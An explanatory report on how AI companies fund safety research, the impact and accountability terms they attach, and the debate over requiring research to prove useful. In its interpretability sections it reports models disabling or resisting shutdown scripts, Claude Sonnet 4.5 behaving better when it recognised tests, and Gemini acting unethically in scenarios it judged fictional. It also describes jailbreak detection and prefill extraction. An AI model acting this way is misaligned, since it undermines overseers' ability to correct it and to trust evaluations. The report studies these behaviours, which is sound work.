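# Impact and accountability requirements for industry-funded AI safety research

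## How AI developers pay for safety research and what they ask in return

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test, for example, whether a chatbot can help an amateur grow a virus. They also look for ways to detect when a model is deceiving its users, or to keep AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) within the limits people set for them. The companies that build the most capable systems pay for much of this work. "Industry-funded safety research" covers all AI safety research that an AI developer supports with cash, computing or staff time, wherever the researchers work.

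An AI developer that funds safety research is paying people to find fault with its own products or similar ones. This funding can involve two kinds of requirement. An impact requirement obliges researchers to promise, pursue or demonstrate impact to get or keep support. Impact means a change outside the research that the research helped to cause, such as a safer model or a different rule. An accountability requirement obliges the researcher or the funder to report, disclose, publish or submit to outside checking.

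### The channels

AI developers fund safety research most directly by employing researchers on in-house teams. The company sets the team's agenda, owns the models and data, and decides which papers to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many findings go unpublished. It can also close the team. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams, superalignment and AGI-readiness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

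In hosted research, people from outside a company depend on its premises, staff, models or data. Anthropic started its fellows programme as a six-month pilot that matched 10 to 15 people with company mentors in areas such as adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave). A later listing, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives a term of four months, a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. The fellow's project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and the goal is a public output such as a paper. Fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, so they seldom depend on data that only the company holds. In one early cohort, over 80% of fellows produced papers. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. A fellow who wants a job therefore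 has some reason to choose a question the mentors like, whatever the formal terms are.

With a direct grant, the company sends money to a researcher elsewhere and has little further involvement. OpenAI's Superalignment grants, an earlier programme, worked like this. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI asked applicants for "great technical research" and a brief email each quarter, and required them to release their results publicly at the end. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants proposed their own projects within the company's theme and ran them on their own premises. OpenAI influenced the research mainly by choosing whom to fund.

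Grants can also come in kind. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credit, valid for a year, to query its public models, and requires them to follow its usage rules. It also points applicants to a policy on sharing and publication.

Companies can fund researchers indirectly, through another organisation. In a pooled fund, several companies or other donors contribute money, and a single body writes the call for proposals, picks the winners and sets the terms on data and publication. Companies also contribute to government programmes, such as the UK AI Security Institute's The Alignment Project, where a public body runs the competition and researchers propose the projects.

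In external assessment, an outside organisation tests a company's model, either for a fee or for free. When the firm Nemesys Insights assessed Amazon's model Nova Premier, Amazon's safety framework defined the danger threshold, and Nemesys chose 120 biology prompts to test the model against it. Three experts scored each answer blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model answered 44 prompts that experts had said it should definitely refuse, and Nemesys concluded that it had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold. Amazon published the result in its own paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

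### From money to impact

Safety research funding pays for a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for models), a dataset or a tool. The funding has an impact only if someone uses that output and the use changes something.

The AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund, paid the biosecurity group SecureBio to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, about fixing problems in virus experiments. The test is the output. If a developer's safety team ran it on a new model, that would be use. If the model scored high and the company therefore added a filter it would not otherwise have added, that would be impact. But developers may never run the test, or may run it and release the model unchanged. The company may also have planned the filter already. Working out how much of a later change is due to a particular piece of research, called attribution in research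 assessment, is often the hardest part.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) covers the first step well. On the second, the Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, reports that the dataset is "now available" to safety teams, regulators and academics, which doesn't show that they have used it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did use it. For the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they chose the models partly by their scores on this benchmark.

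Hong and colleagues studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

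The Virology Capabilities Test is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. A proxy can be widely used and still track its goal badly, so the number of users is a poor substitute for evidence of impact. The trial doesn't settle how badly this test tracks its goal. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooling all the tasks put the likely benefit of AI at about 1.4-fold, with a range from a modest handicap to a 2.6-fold gain. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

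### What a requirement can demand, and of whom

The same demand looks quite different depending on who has to meet it.

| Demand | On the researcher | On the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An output | Finish a paper, benchmark or dataset by a set date | Spend a pledged sum, or share of computing, on safety |
| Evidence of impact | Argue beforehand, or show afterwards, that the work makes AI safer | Show which decisions changed because of the research |
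| Regular reports | Update the funder on progress | Tell the public or a regulator what it funded and what came of it |
| Disclosure | Declare funding and conflicts of interest | Declare grants, their terms and any right to review papers |
| Publication | Release the results | Release results that it holds, including unwelcome ones |
| Outside checking | Submit to peer review | Let an external assessor examine its models or records |

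The programme terms described above are mostly in the middle column. For instance, OpenAI's quarterly email is a report from the researcher, and OpenAI did not promise in those answers to applicants to report what it did with the research.

Impact requirements also differ in timing, although funders often use the same word for promised and demonstrated impact. An applicant can promise impact in a few paragraphs of forecast. Demonstrating it requires tracing how an output affected other people's decisions, perhaps years later, and separating its influence from other causes.

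### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an officer of each company or its AI division sits on the Forum's board. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million; the fund is $12 million according to the Forum's annual report. The money came from the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

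At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes that administration as independent. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients whom the fund had approached, and it paid only for research on models already in public use. The fund promised to publish research outcomes on its website.

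The second round was an open competition, with calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The biosecurity call (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024) lists "Impact" first among its criteria. Reviewers were to judge a proposal's potential to improve safety measures, including whether it could be applied in practice and how likely its results were to be used. Applicants also had to set milestones, plan for feedback from other researchers and favor open licensing unless release would be dangerous. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000, or $500,000 under the call on agents (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). Both calls request a forecast of impact without setting out a way to test whether it came true.

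As a safeguard, the fund also declared in its calls that it was independent of its donors and promised not to reject proposals because the applicants were critical of those donors. But the calls limited funding to technical research, so a study of how companies respond to bad safety news would probably have been ineligible, even if the reviewers were open to critics.

Proposals were due in January 2025. In June Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded the grants in November. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated 11 December 2025, lists 11 winners from over 100 proposals, and the annual report gives the total as more than $5.2 million. The winners included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), Morgan State University, which is comparing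 people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights, the firm that tested Amazon's model. The Forum says its review process was rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers.

The donors' own industry body therefore now manages a fund that once had an outside administrator. This reduces the fund's distance from its donors, but it isn't evidence that anyone steered a grant, and a monitor for scheming agents is not a flattering subject for a company that sells agents. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck will have more say over the research questions than the reviewers of an open call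 had.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the fund's results. In June 2025 its *Latest from the FMF* described two completed benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by Nemesys. The Forum was withholding the second pending a review of whether its release would help attackers. Six months later the annual report described the same two benchmarks and still listed the second as forthcoming. Neither document identifies a model, safeguard or rule that changed because of the benchmarks. As of September 2026, the Forum's news list shows no later item on the fund's results.

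This is unsurprising for the second round, since its year-long projects began in late 2025 and are only now ending. The thin record on the first round is harder to excuse. Its grantees may well have published their own papers, so the gap in the fund's reporting is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

The Forum also helped to pay for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for which the funding terms are unusually clear. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication, and two of the funders, the Forum and the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, each had one seat on it. There are good reasons to check research on viruses before release. However, the trial found no significant help from AI, which was a welcome result for AI companies, so its publication is weak evidence of how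 the board would have handled an alarming one.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of agents and severe misuse. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reported a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Together these come to up to roughly $150,000 per fellow over the whole term.

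In return, OpenAI expects each fellow to produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the programme. This is an output requirement, so a fellow could meet it with a paper that nobody uses. A fellow who privately persuaded an OpenAI engineer to fix a serious flaw, but produced no such output, would not meet it.

OpenAI influences which questions fellows study through the list of priorities, the selection process (which includes interviews with mentors, according to Exame) and the mentoring itself. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The lack of access probably makes it easier to publish, since fellows hold few company secrets, but it rules out questions that only internal records could answer, such as whether the company acts on its own safety tests. The term of under five months also favours questions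 that can be answered quickly.

In the announcement, OpenAI does not commit to responding to what fellows find or say whether it can review their papers before release. The first fellows have until February 2027 to deliver, so there is no record of results to judge yet.

### What people disagree about

Some people would require researchers to show that their work is useful, because money and time are limited and a safety method protects people only if someone applies it. Others would let researchers choose their own questions, arguing that valuable results are hard to foresee and that requiring visible impact pushes people towards work whose impact is easiest to show. Still others would place the duties on the company, which holds the models and the records and is often the only party able to act on a finding. These positions can be partly combined, but their supporters disagree on four factual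 questions: whether company money changes what people study, whether impact requirements change it, whether reports to funders show if research had an effect, and whether contracts and intermediaries protect findings that a funder doesn't want published.

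## The case for requiring safety research to prove useful

Researchers can easily do safety work that makes no real progress. A team can spend a year improving a metric, publish the results and still not know whether anyone could use them to make an AI system safer. People who want research to prove useful add that dangerous systems may arrive soon, so the field can't lose many years this way. They propose regularly checking the work against a task that matters to someone outside the specialty.

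The fullest version of this argument comes from the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The team used to aim at complete reverse-engineering, an account of a model's whole computation that a person could follow. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this aim over the past year. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why and urges other researchers to do the same.

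The group's overriding goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, to go well. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives within two to five years. But the argument for testing research doesn't depend on those dates. The researchers think frequent feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps.

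### The year spent on sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence is its own experience in 2024. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise, because the model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns across the list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It approximates a list of activations, x, as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

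x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum toward x and nearly all the f's to zero, so that a handful of patterns accounts for any one piece of text. Researchers then try to name each pattern by looking at which texts activate it.

The team compared designs by their reconstruction error, the gap between x and the sum, at a given level of sparsity. The error fell but never reached zero, and nobody could say what a lower error meant for understanding a model or how low it had to go. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), said in the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024."

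Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect a user's harmful intent, even in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). This task can be described without mentioning interpretability. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier built from a few meaningful patterns should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

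They used a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, with 4,046 training examples. The harder test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the classifiers' training data. It also included harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single pattern from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 patterns it could, and it also worked on new prompts of a familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

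The autoencoders' one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in ending with brackets. The researchers removed these clues before the comparison, which slightly disadvantaged the autoencoders, because a linear probe trained on the uncorrected data might have learned the clues. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such flaws too. Two of the DeepMind researchers co-authored that study, so its support isn't wholly independent. Its companion piece, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

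Smith and colleagues acknowledged that losing one comparison wouldn't have justified a change of direction, but they also pointed to other groups' disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where autoencoders beat simple methods. The team cut back its work on them and later concluded that they are good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler tools usually work better when researchers already know what they want to find.

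This is good evidence that a field's own measure can improve for months without showing whether the work is useful. But it is only one team's experience with one technique, and the team noticed the problem without a funder's help.

### From a distant goal to a task for today

The team now ties each project to a goal that would help AGI go well, which it calls a North Star. It then tracks progress towards that goal with a proxy task on current models. Google DeepMind gives these examples:

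| Goal | Proxy task |
| --- | --- |
| Stop future models acting differently when tested | Take a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress its awareness of them |
| Find hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a known goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
| Detect deception in future systems | Catch a current model lying in a natural setting, such as when asked whether it faked a test |
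| Control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error was a poor proxy by that standard. A proxy task can still test understanding. For example, if a researcher thinks a certain pattern of activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, anyone can test this by removing the pattern and checking whether the refusals stop.

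Some projects start from curiosity instead. For these, the team recommends choosing a setting likely to matter for several reasons, such as concerning behaviour in a deployed model, and exploring it freely for a fixed period. The team itself aims for two weeks. The researchers then look for a proxy task, one that would confirm what they think they have found, and they may choose it after the fact. If they can't find one, they move to another approach or project. They can extend the period, but the team advises doing so only once without a proxy task. It accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer.

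The team also tries the simplest methods first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

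### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

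Researchers at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey then compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one implying a test and the other a real situation. They subtracted the difference from the activations while the model worked, a technique called steering. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when steering partly suppressed its awareness that it was being tested. The most effective version needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders worked no better.

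Hua is more guarded in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, noting that Anthropic steered with autoencoder patterns as well as pairs of prompts, and that misaligned responses sometimes increased. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise reports an increase "in some cases". The 8% is therefore best read as a result on particular tests, not as the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

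Steering could also have caused the misbehaviour. If the subtracted difference contained something related to misalignment as well as to testing, removing it might have made a well-behaved model act badly. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely here. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what steering should produce. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment. They had built the steering pattern from the model before that training, so the pattern couldn't simply have reflected what the training added. This makes the method more credible, though it can't show what happened inside Sonnet 4.5.

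The case still supports the argument well. One of Anthropic's safety tests no longer measured what it was meant to, and a method that needed few resources exposed the problem before release. But Google DeepMind doesn't identify any decision that Anthropic made differently as a result, and impact in the strict sense requires a changed decision.

### What the team dropped and what followed

The team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and stopped giving priority to basic work on sparse autoencoders. It also became warier of studying very small models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind listed the questions it now favours: whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, whether a monitor that uses little compute can catch misbehaviour as it happens, what changed inside a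 model after a given piece of safety training, and how researchers can interpret a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

The Google DeepMind team had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders but had not abandoned them. Later the same month it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free set of interpretability tools for outside researchers that includes sparse autoencoders.

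The clearest example of impact since then is the use of probes in Google's products. The linear probe had been a less exciting alternative in the 2025 experiment, and Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), written on behalf of DeepMind's wider AGI safety team, reports that the interpretability team worked on probes and helped put Gemini's safeguards against misuse into production. Shah and Farquhar don't say how much misuse the probes catch.

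They also report that the team built AI agents that compare two versions of a model and tell safety researchers what training changed, and that several projects at the company have used these agents. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team traced most of Gemini's good behaviour to the initial training on large amounts of text and to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. The researchers had expected later stages of training to matter more, and said the finding would inform their future safety work.

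Google DeepMind's June 2026 paper *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* complicates the lesson of Sonnet 4.5. The team tested Gemini on three sets of artificial scenarios, including 40 in which an assigned task conflicted with ethics. When Gemini's reasoning clearly showed that it thought a scenario was fictional, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was a puzzle or a role-play. The researchers had no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour.

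Models that are aware of a test can therefore behave better or worse, depending on what they think the test is for. Suppressing that awareness is still worthwhile when a model seems to behave perfectly, because it may reveal hidden problems. It tells researchers less about a model that already misbehaves because it thinks it is playing a game. If steering improved that model's behaviour, the improvement would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. The team presented a neat proxy task as an example in December and had found an important limit to it by June, as the method is supposed to allow.

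These results show that the new approach can produce things people use, but not that it produces more of them than the old one would have, because nobody ran the two side by side. Most of the evidence also comes from the people who made the change, including Shah and Farquhar's belief that it significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Google DeepMind raises this concern about its own use of proxy tasks. Suppose the task is to detect lies in test examples from models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. A detector that looks for such admissions would score very well but miss a model that deceives strategically.

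The steering experiment shows the same danger. A researcher rewarded for raising the measured rate of misalignment could search for whatever pattern makes a model behave worst. The 8% figure is informative only because the researchers were trying to suppress the model's awareness of the test, not to raise the misalignment rate.

The team replies that researchers should keep asking how a high score on a proxy task could mislead them, try the method on different data, and replace the task once it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it works best for failures that show up in current models. For example, forcing a model's answer to begin with chosen words, such as "My secret plan is", is a very effective way to extract its secrets today. A reader of the team's post predicted that more capable models would learn to resist this, and suggested training current models to expect the trick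 and testing the method on them. The team was open to such narrow tests but preferred to study natural behaviour in real models where it could be found, though either choice involves a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

Reconstruction error was a proxy too, and the team had spent months improving it, so Goodhart's law isn't a reason to go back to it. A team will find it harder to fool itself with an outside task, provided that someone is free to change the task.

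### When a safety score measures capability

Another weakness of requiring progress on safety benchmarks is that models may score better on them simply because they are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *Safetywashing*, well before DeepMind's change of course. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They recorded the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a rough measure of general capability. Each model's value on it became its capability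 score.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and 0% would mean no consistent relationship. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers were using to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these "alignment" scores tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary capability tests did. The amount of computing used in training predicted the alignment scores almost as well as capability did.

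A company could therefore raise such a score by training a bigger model, and a grant that rewarded the score would pay for capability. However, the finding is narrower than the word "safetywashing" suggests. A more capable model may be safer in some respects, for instance by making fewer careless mistakes. When a benchmark's correlation with capability is high, a better score is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement, which is the attribution problem again. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. They recommended reporting the correlation with capability for new safety benchmarks. A funder could extend this by asking whether a method improves safety among models of similar capability.

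The models in that study are now old, but the problem has persisted and taken a new form. Sonnet 4.5 scored better on Anthropic's tests partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. Better safety training could explain that pattern as well as greater capability could. Sonnet 5's outputs also mentioned being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models did, although Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour.

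### The defence of full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the aim that DeepMind's team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argues that full understanding would let researchers distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour that look the same from outside, such as whether or not it is scheming. Gao also argues that full understanding should stay useful for longer, because AGI will probably differ a lot from current models, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

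Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but thinks the pursuit of full understanding can provide it. One of Gao's tests is whether a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour is necessary and sufficient. Researchers disable every part of the model outside the explanation and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 the best-known explanation of a simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. OpenAI's recent method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the method requires training new, more interpretable models from scratch.

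DeepMind's team would judge reverse-engineering by its results on outside tasks, while Gao would use stricter versions of interpretability's internal measures. Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest of these. The history of sparse autoencoders is a reason to distrust internal measures, although Gao's tests are more meaningful than reconstruction error because they check whether an explanation accounts for what the model does.

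A sceptical reader replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that an explanation which leaves detail out can't rule out hidden structure. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford University, responds to this sort of doubt by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that biologists haven't given up. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't establish how long a funder should wait.

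David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability laboratory, defends curiosity more broadly. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recalls that Galileo improved a telescope that was useful for spotting ships, then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. After a reader objected that Galileo had hardly been idle, Bau added that the major astronomical dispute of the day had shaped Galileo's curiosity. The corrected story is more compatible with DeepMind's position, which also leaves room for exploration guided by a serious question.

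Developers haven't agreed on one test of whether safety research is useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes new work on sparse autoencoders from the company's fellows programme. This variety is useful because if every company applied the same test, a mistake in it would affect the whole field.

### When someone else sets the test

The Google DeepMind team chose this discipline for itself. It anticipates the suspicion that its researchers needed to prove themselves useful to Google, and replies that they have a lot of autonomy and simply think this is the best approach. The team wants the field to do more pragmatic work, but accepts that some researchers should be guided only by curiosity. A funder who made this advice a condition of funding would be going further than the team does.

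DeepMind's researchers could report that their technique had lost to a simple probe, keep their salaries and start on something else. A grantee whose renewal depends on demonstrated impact could lose funding after such a result, and so has a reason to choose an easier task or a weaker method to compare against. The grantee would also lose some freedom to change the task, which was the DeepMind team's main protection against Goodhart's law.

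The timing of the requirement also matters. DeepMind's researchers may pick a proxy task after they have found something interesting, whereas applicants to the AI Safety Fund had to forecast their impact before they began. Requiring a forecast favours questions with a foreseeable use. This is also a familiar worry about the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, which has scored impact since 2014.

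The Sonnet 4.5 work would have fitted such a form badly. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. Another project Lindsey supervised, on what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" character, went on for a month or two without a clear goal before producing something testable. Google DeepMind thinks this team's judgement and early access to new models justify looser rules. A funder would have to decide who else should get them, probably before seeing any results.

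An employer has its own interests in what its safety researchers work on. Shah and Farquhar write that DeepMind's safety researchers used to avoid current priorities for Gemini because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now the researchers "focus more on landing things in production". The safety reason given is that current models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research. That may well be right, and nothing suggests that Google dictated the change. But a company selling Gemini would also want this change, so an outsider can't tell from the choice of projects alone whether safety or the product is driving it.

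Outside researchers would find the same requirement harder to meet. Researchers need access to a model's activations to steer it, and they need the company's cooperation to get a safeguard into production. An OpenAI safety fellow without either could find a serious flaw and still be unable to show that the finding changed anything.

A funder could keep much of the benefit with a less demanding condition. It could require researchers to compare their method with a simple alternative and publish the result, whichever method does better. The researchers would choose the task for the comparison and could change it if they explained why. The sparse autoencoder work would have met this condition, even though the method failed.

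## The case for leaving the choice of questions to researchers

Some safety research does not yet have a task on which researchers can compare a new method with a simple one. A mathematician who studies what an AI system could hide from its overseers, for example, might prove a theorem years before anyone builds a system the theorem applies to. People who favor letting researchers choose their own questions think much valuable work starts this way. They argue that because nobody can tell in advance which safety research will matter, outside funders should pay for a variety of ideas and judge the work on its scientific quality.

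### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The classic version of this argument is "The Republic of Science", a 1962 essay by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. Nobody can plan the work in advance, because each piece someone fits changes what the others can usefully try next. They do best if they work in sight of one another and each looks for the next step that suits them. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate this way by reading each other's results, and that a central authority would limit the group to what the person in charge could think of.

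Polanyi thought practical benefits were even harder to plan, because nobody can foresee a discovery and its uses are incidental to it. He recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. But a funder can't judge from one case how often research that looks useless turns out to matter.

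Polanyi did expect scientists to answer to one another. They would judge work on its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and each would watch over neighboring fields.

The essay defends science pursued for its own sake, whereas people fund AI safety research for a practical purpose. Unpredictability is a problem for both, but a safety funder can't be content with accidental benefits.

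### OpenAI's version

OpenAI announced a gift on 19 February 2026 to The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can explore conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. It also expects that fundamental breakthroughs could change the alignment problem, so it calls for "uncorrelated" outside work and wants some research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

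The $7.5 million was about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund that now exceeded £27 million. This is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder (and Transformer's main funder), had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

Polanyi wanted scientists to choose their own questions because he thought they knew best where to look next, whereas OpenAI's reason is that it wants outside teams to pursue different approaches. Researchers who choose for themselves won't necessarily do that, since the same fashionable method may offer all of them the easiest papers and the best jobs. A funder who wants variety may have to select for it. UK AISI did so to some extent when it chose to list research areas it thought the AI safety community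 underrated.

### Ten projects on one assumption or on ten

A small calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose a funder can support ten projects, each depending on an assumption about future AI systems, for example that they will write out their reasoning honestly. Each assumption has a 20% chance of being true. A project has a 50% chance of success if its assumption is true and fails otherwise, so each project has a 10% chance of success overall.

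If all ten projects depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.20

If they depend on ten unrelated assumptions, the chance is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The varied and uniform portfolios both produce one success on average, but the uniform one usually produces none and occasionally about five. If one working method would be enough because developers could copy it, a funder should prefer the varied portfolio. If five methods would be worth five times as much as one, the funder has no reason to prefer either.

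Now suppose the funder tests each project's usefulness on current models after spending a quarter of its budget, and drops the projects that fail. Suppose also that half of the projects that would eventually have succeeded fail the test, because their uses aren't visible yet. The varied portfolio's chance of at least one success falls from 65% to 40%. The uniform portfolio's chance barely changes, because if its assumption is true, it would still have successes after losing half of them.

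This understates the test's value, though, because the funder can spend the savings on new projects. If the test also stops 80% of the projects that would have failed, the funder can start about 24 projects on the same budget instead of ten. If it stops only half of them, it is no better than a coin toss, and the funder can start 16.

| Chance of at least one success | One shared assumption | Different assumptions |
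| --- | --- | --- |
| No early test | 20% | 65% |
| Early test, savings not spent | 19% | 40% |
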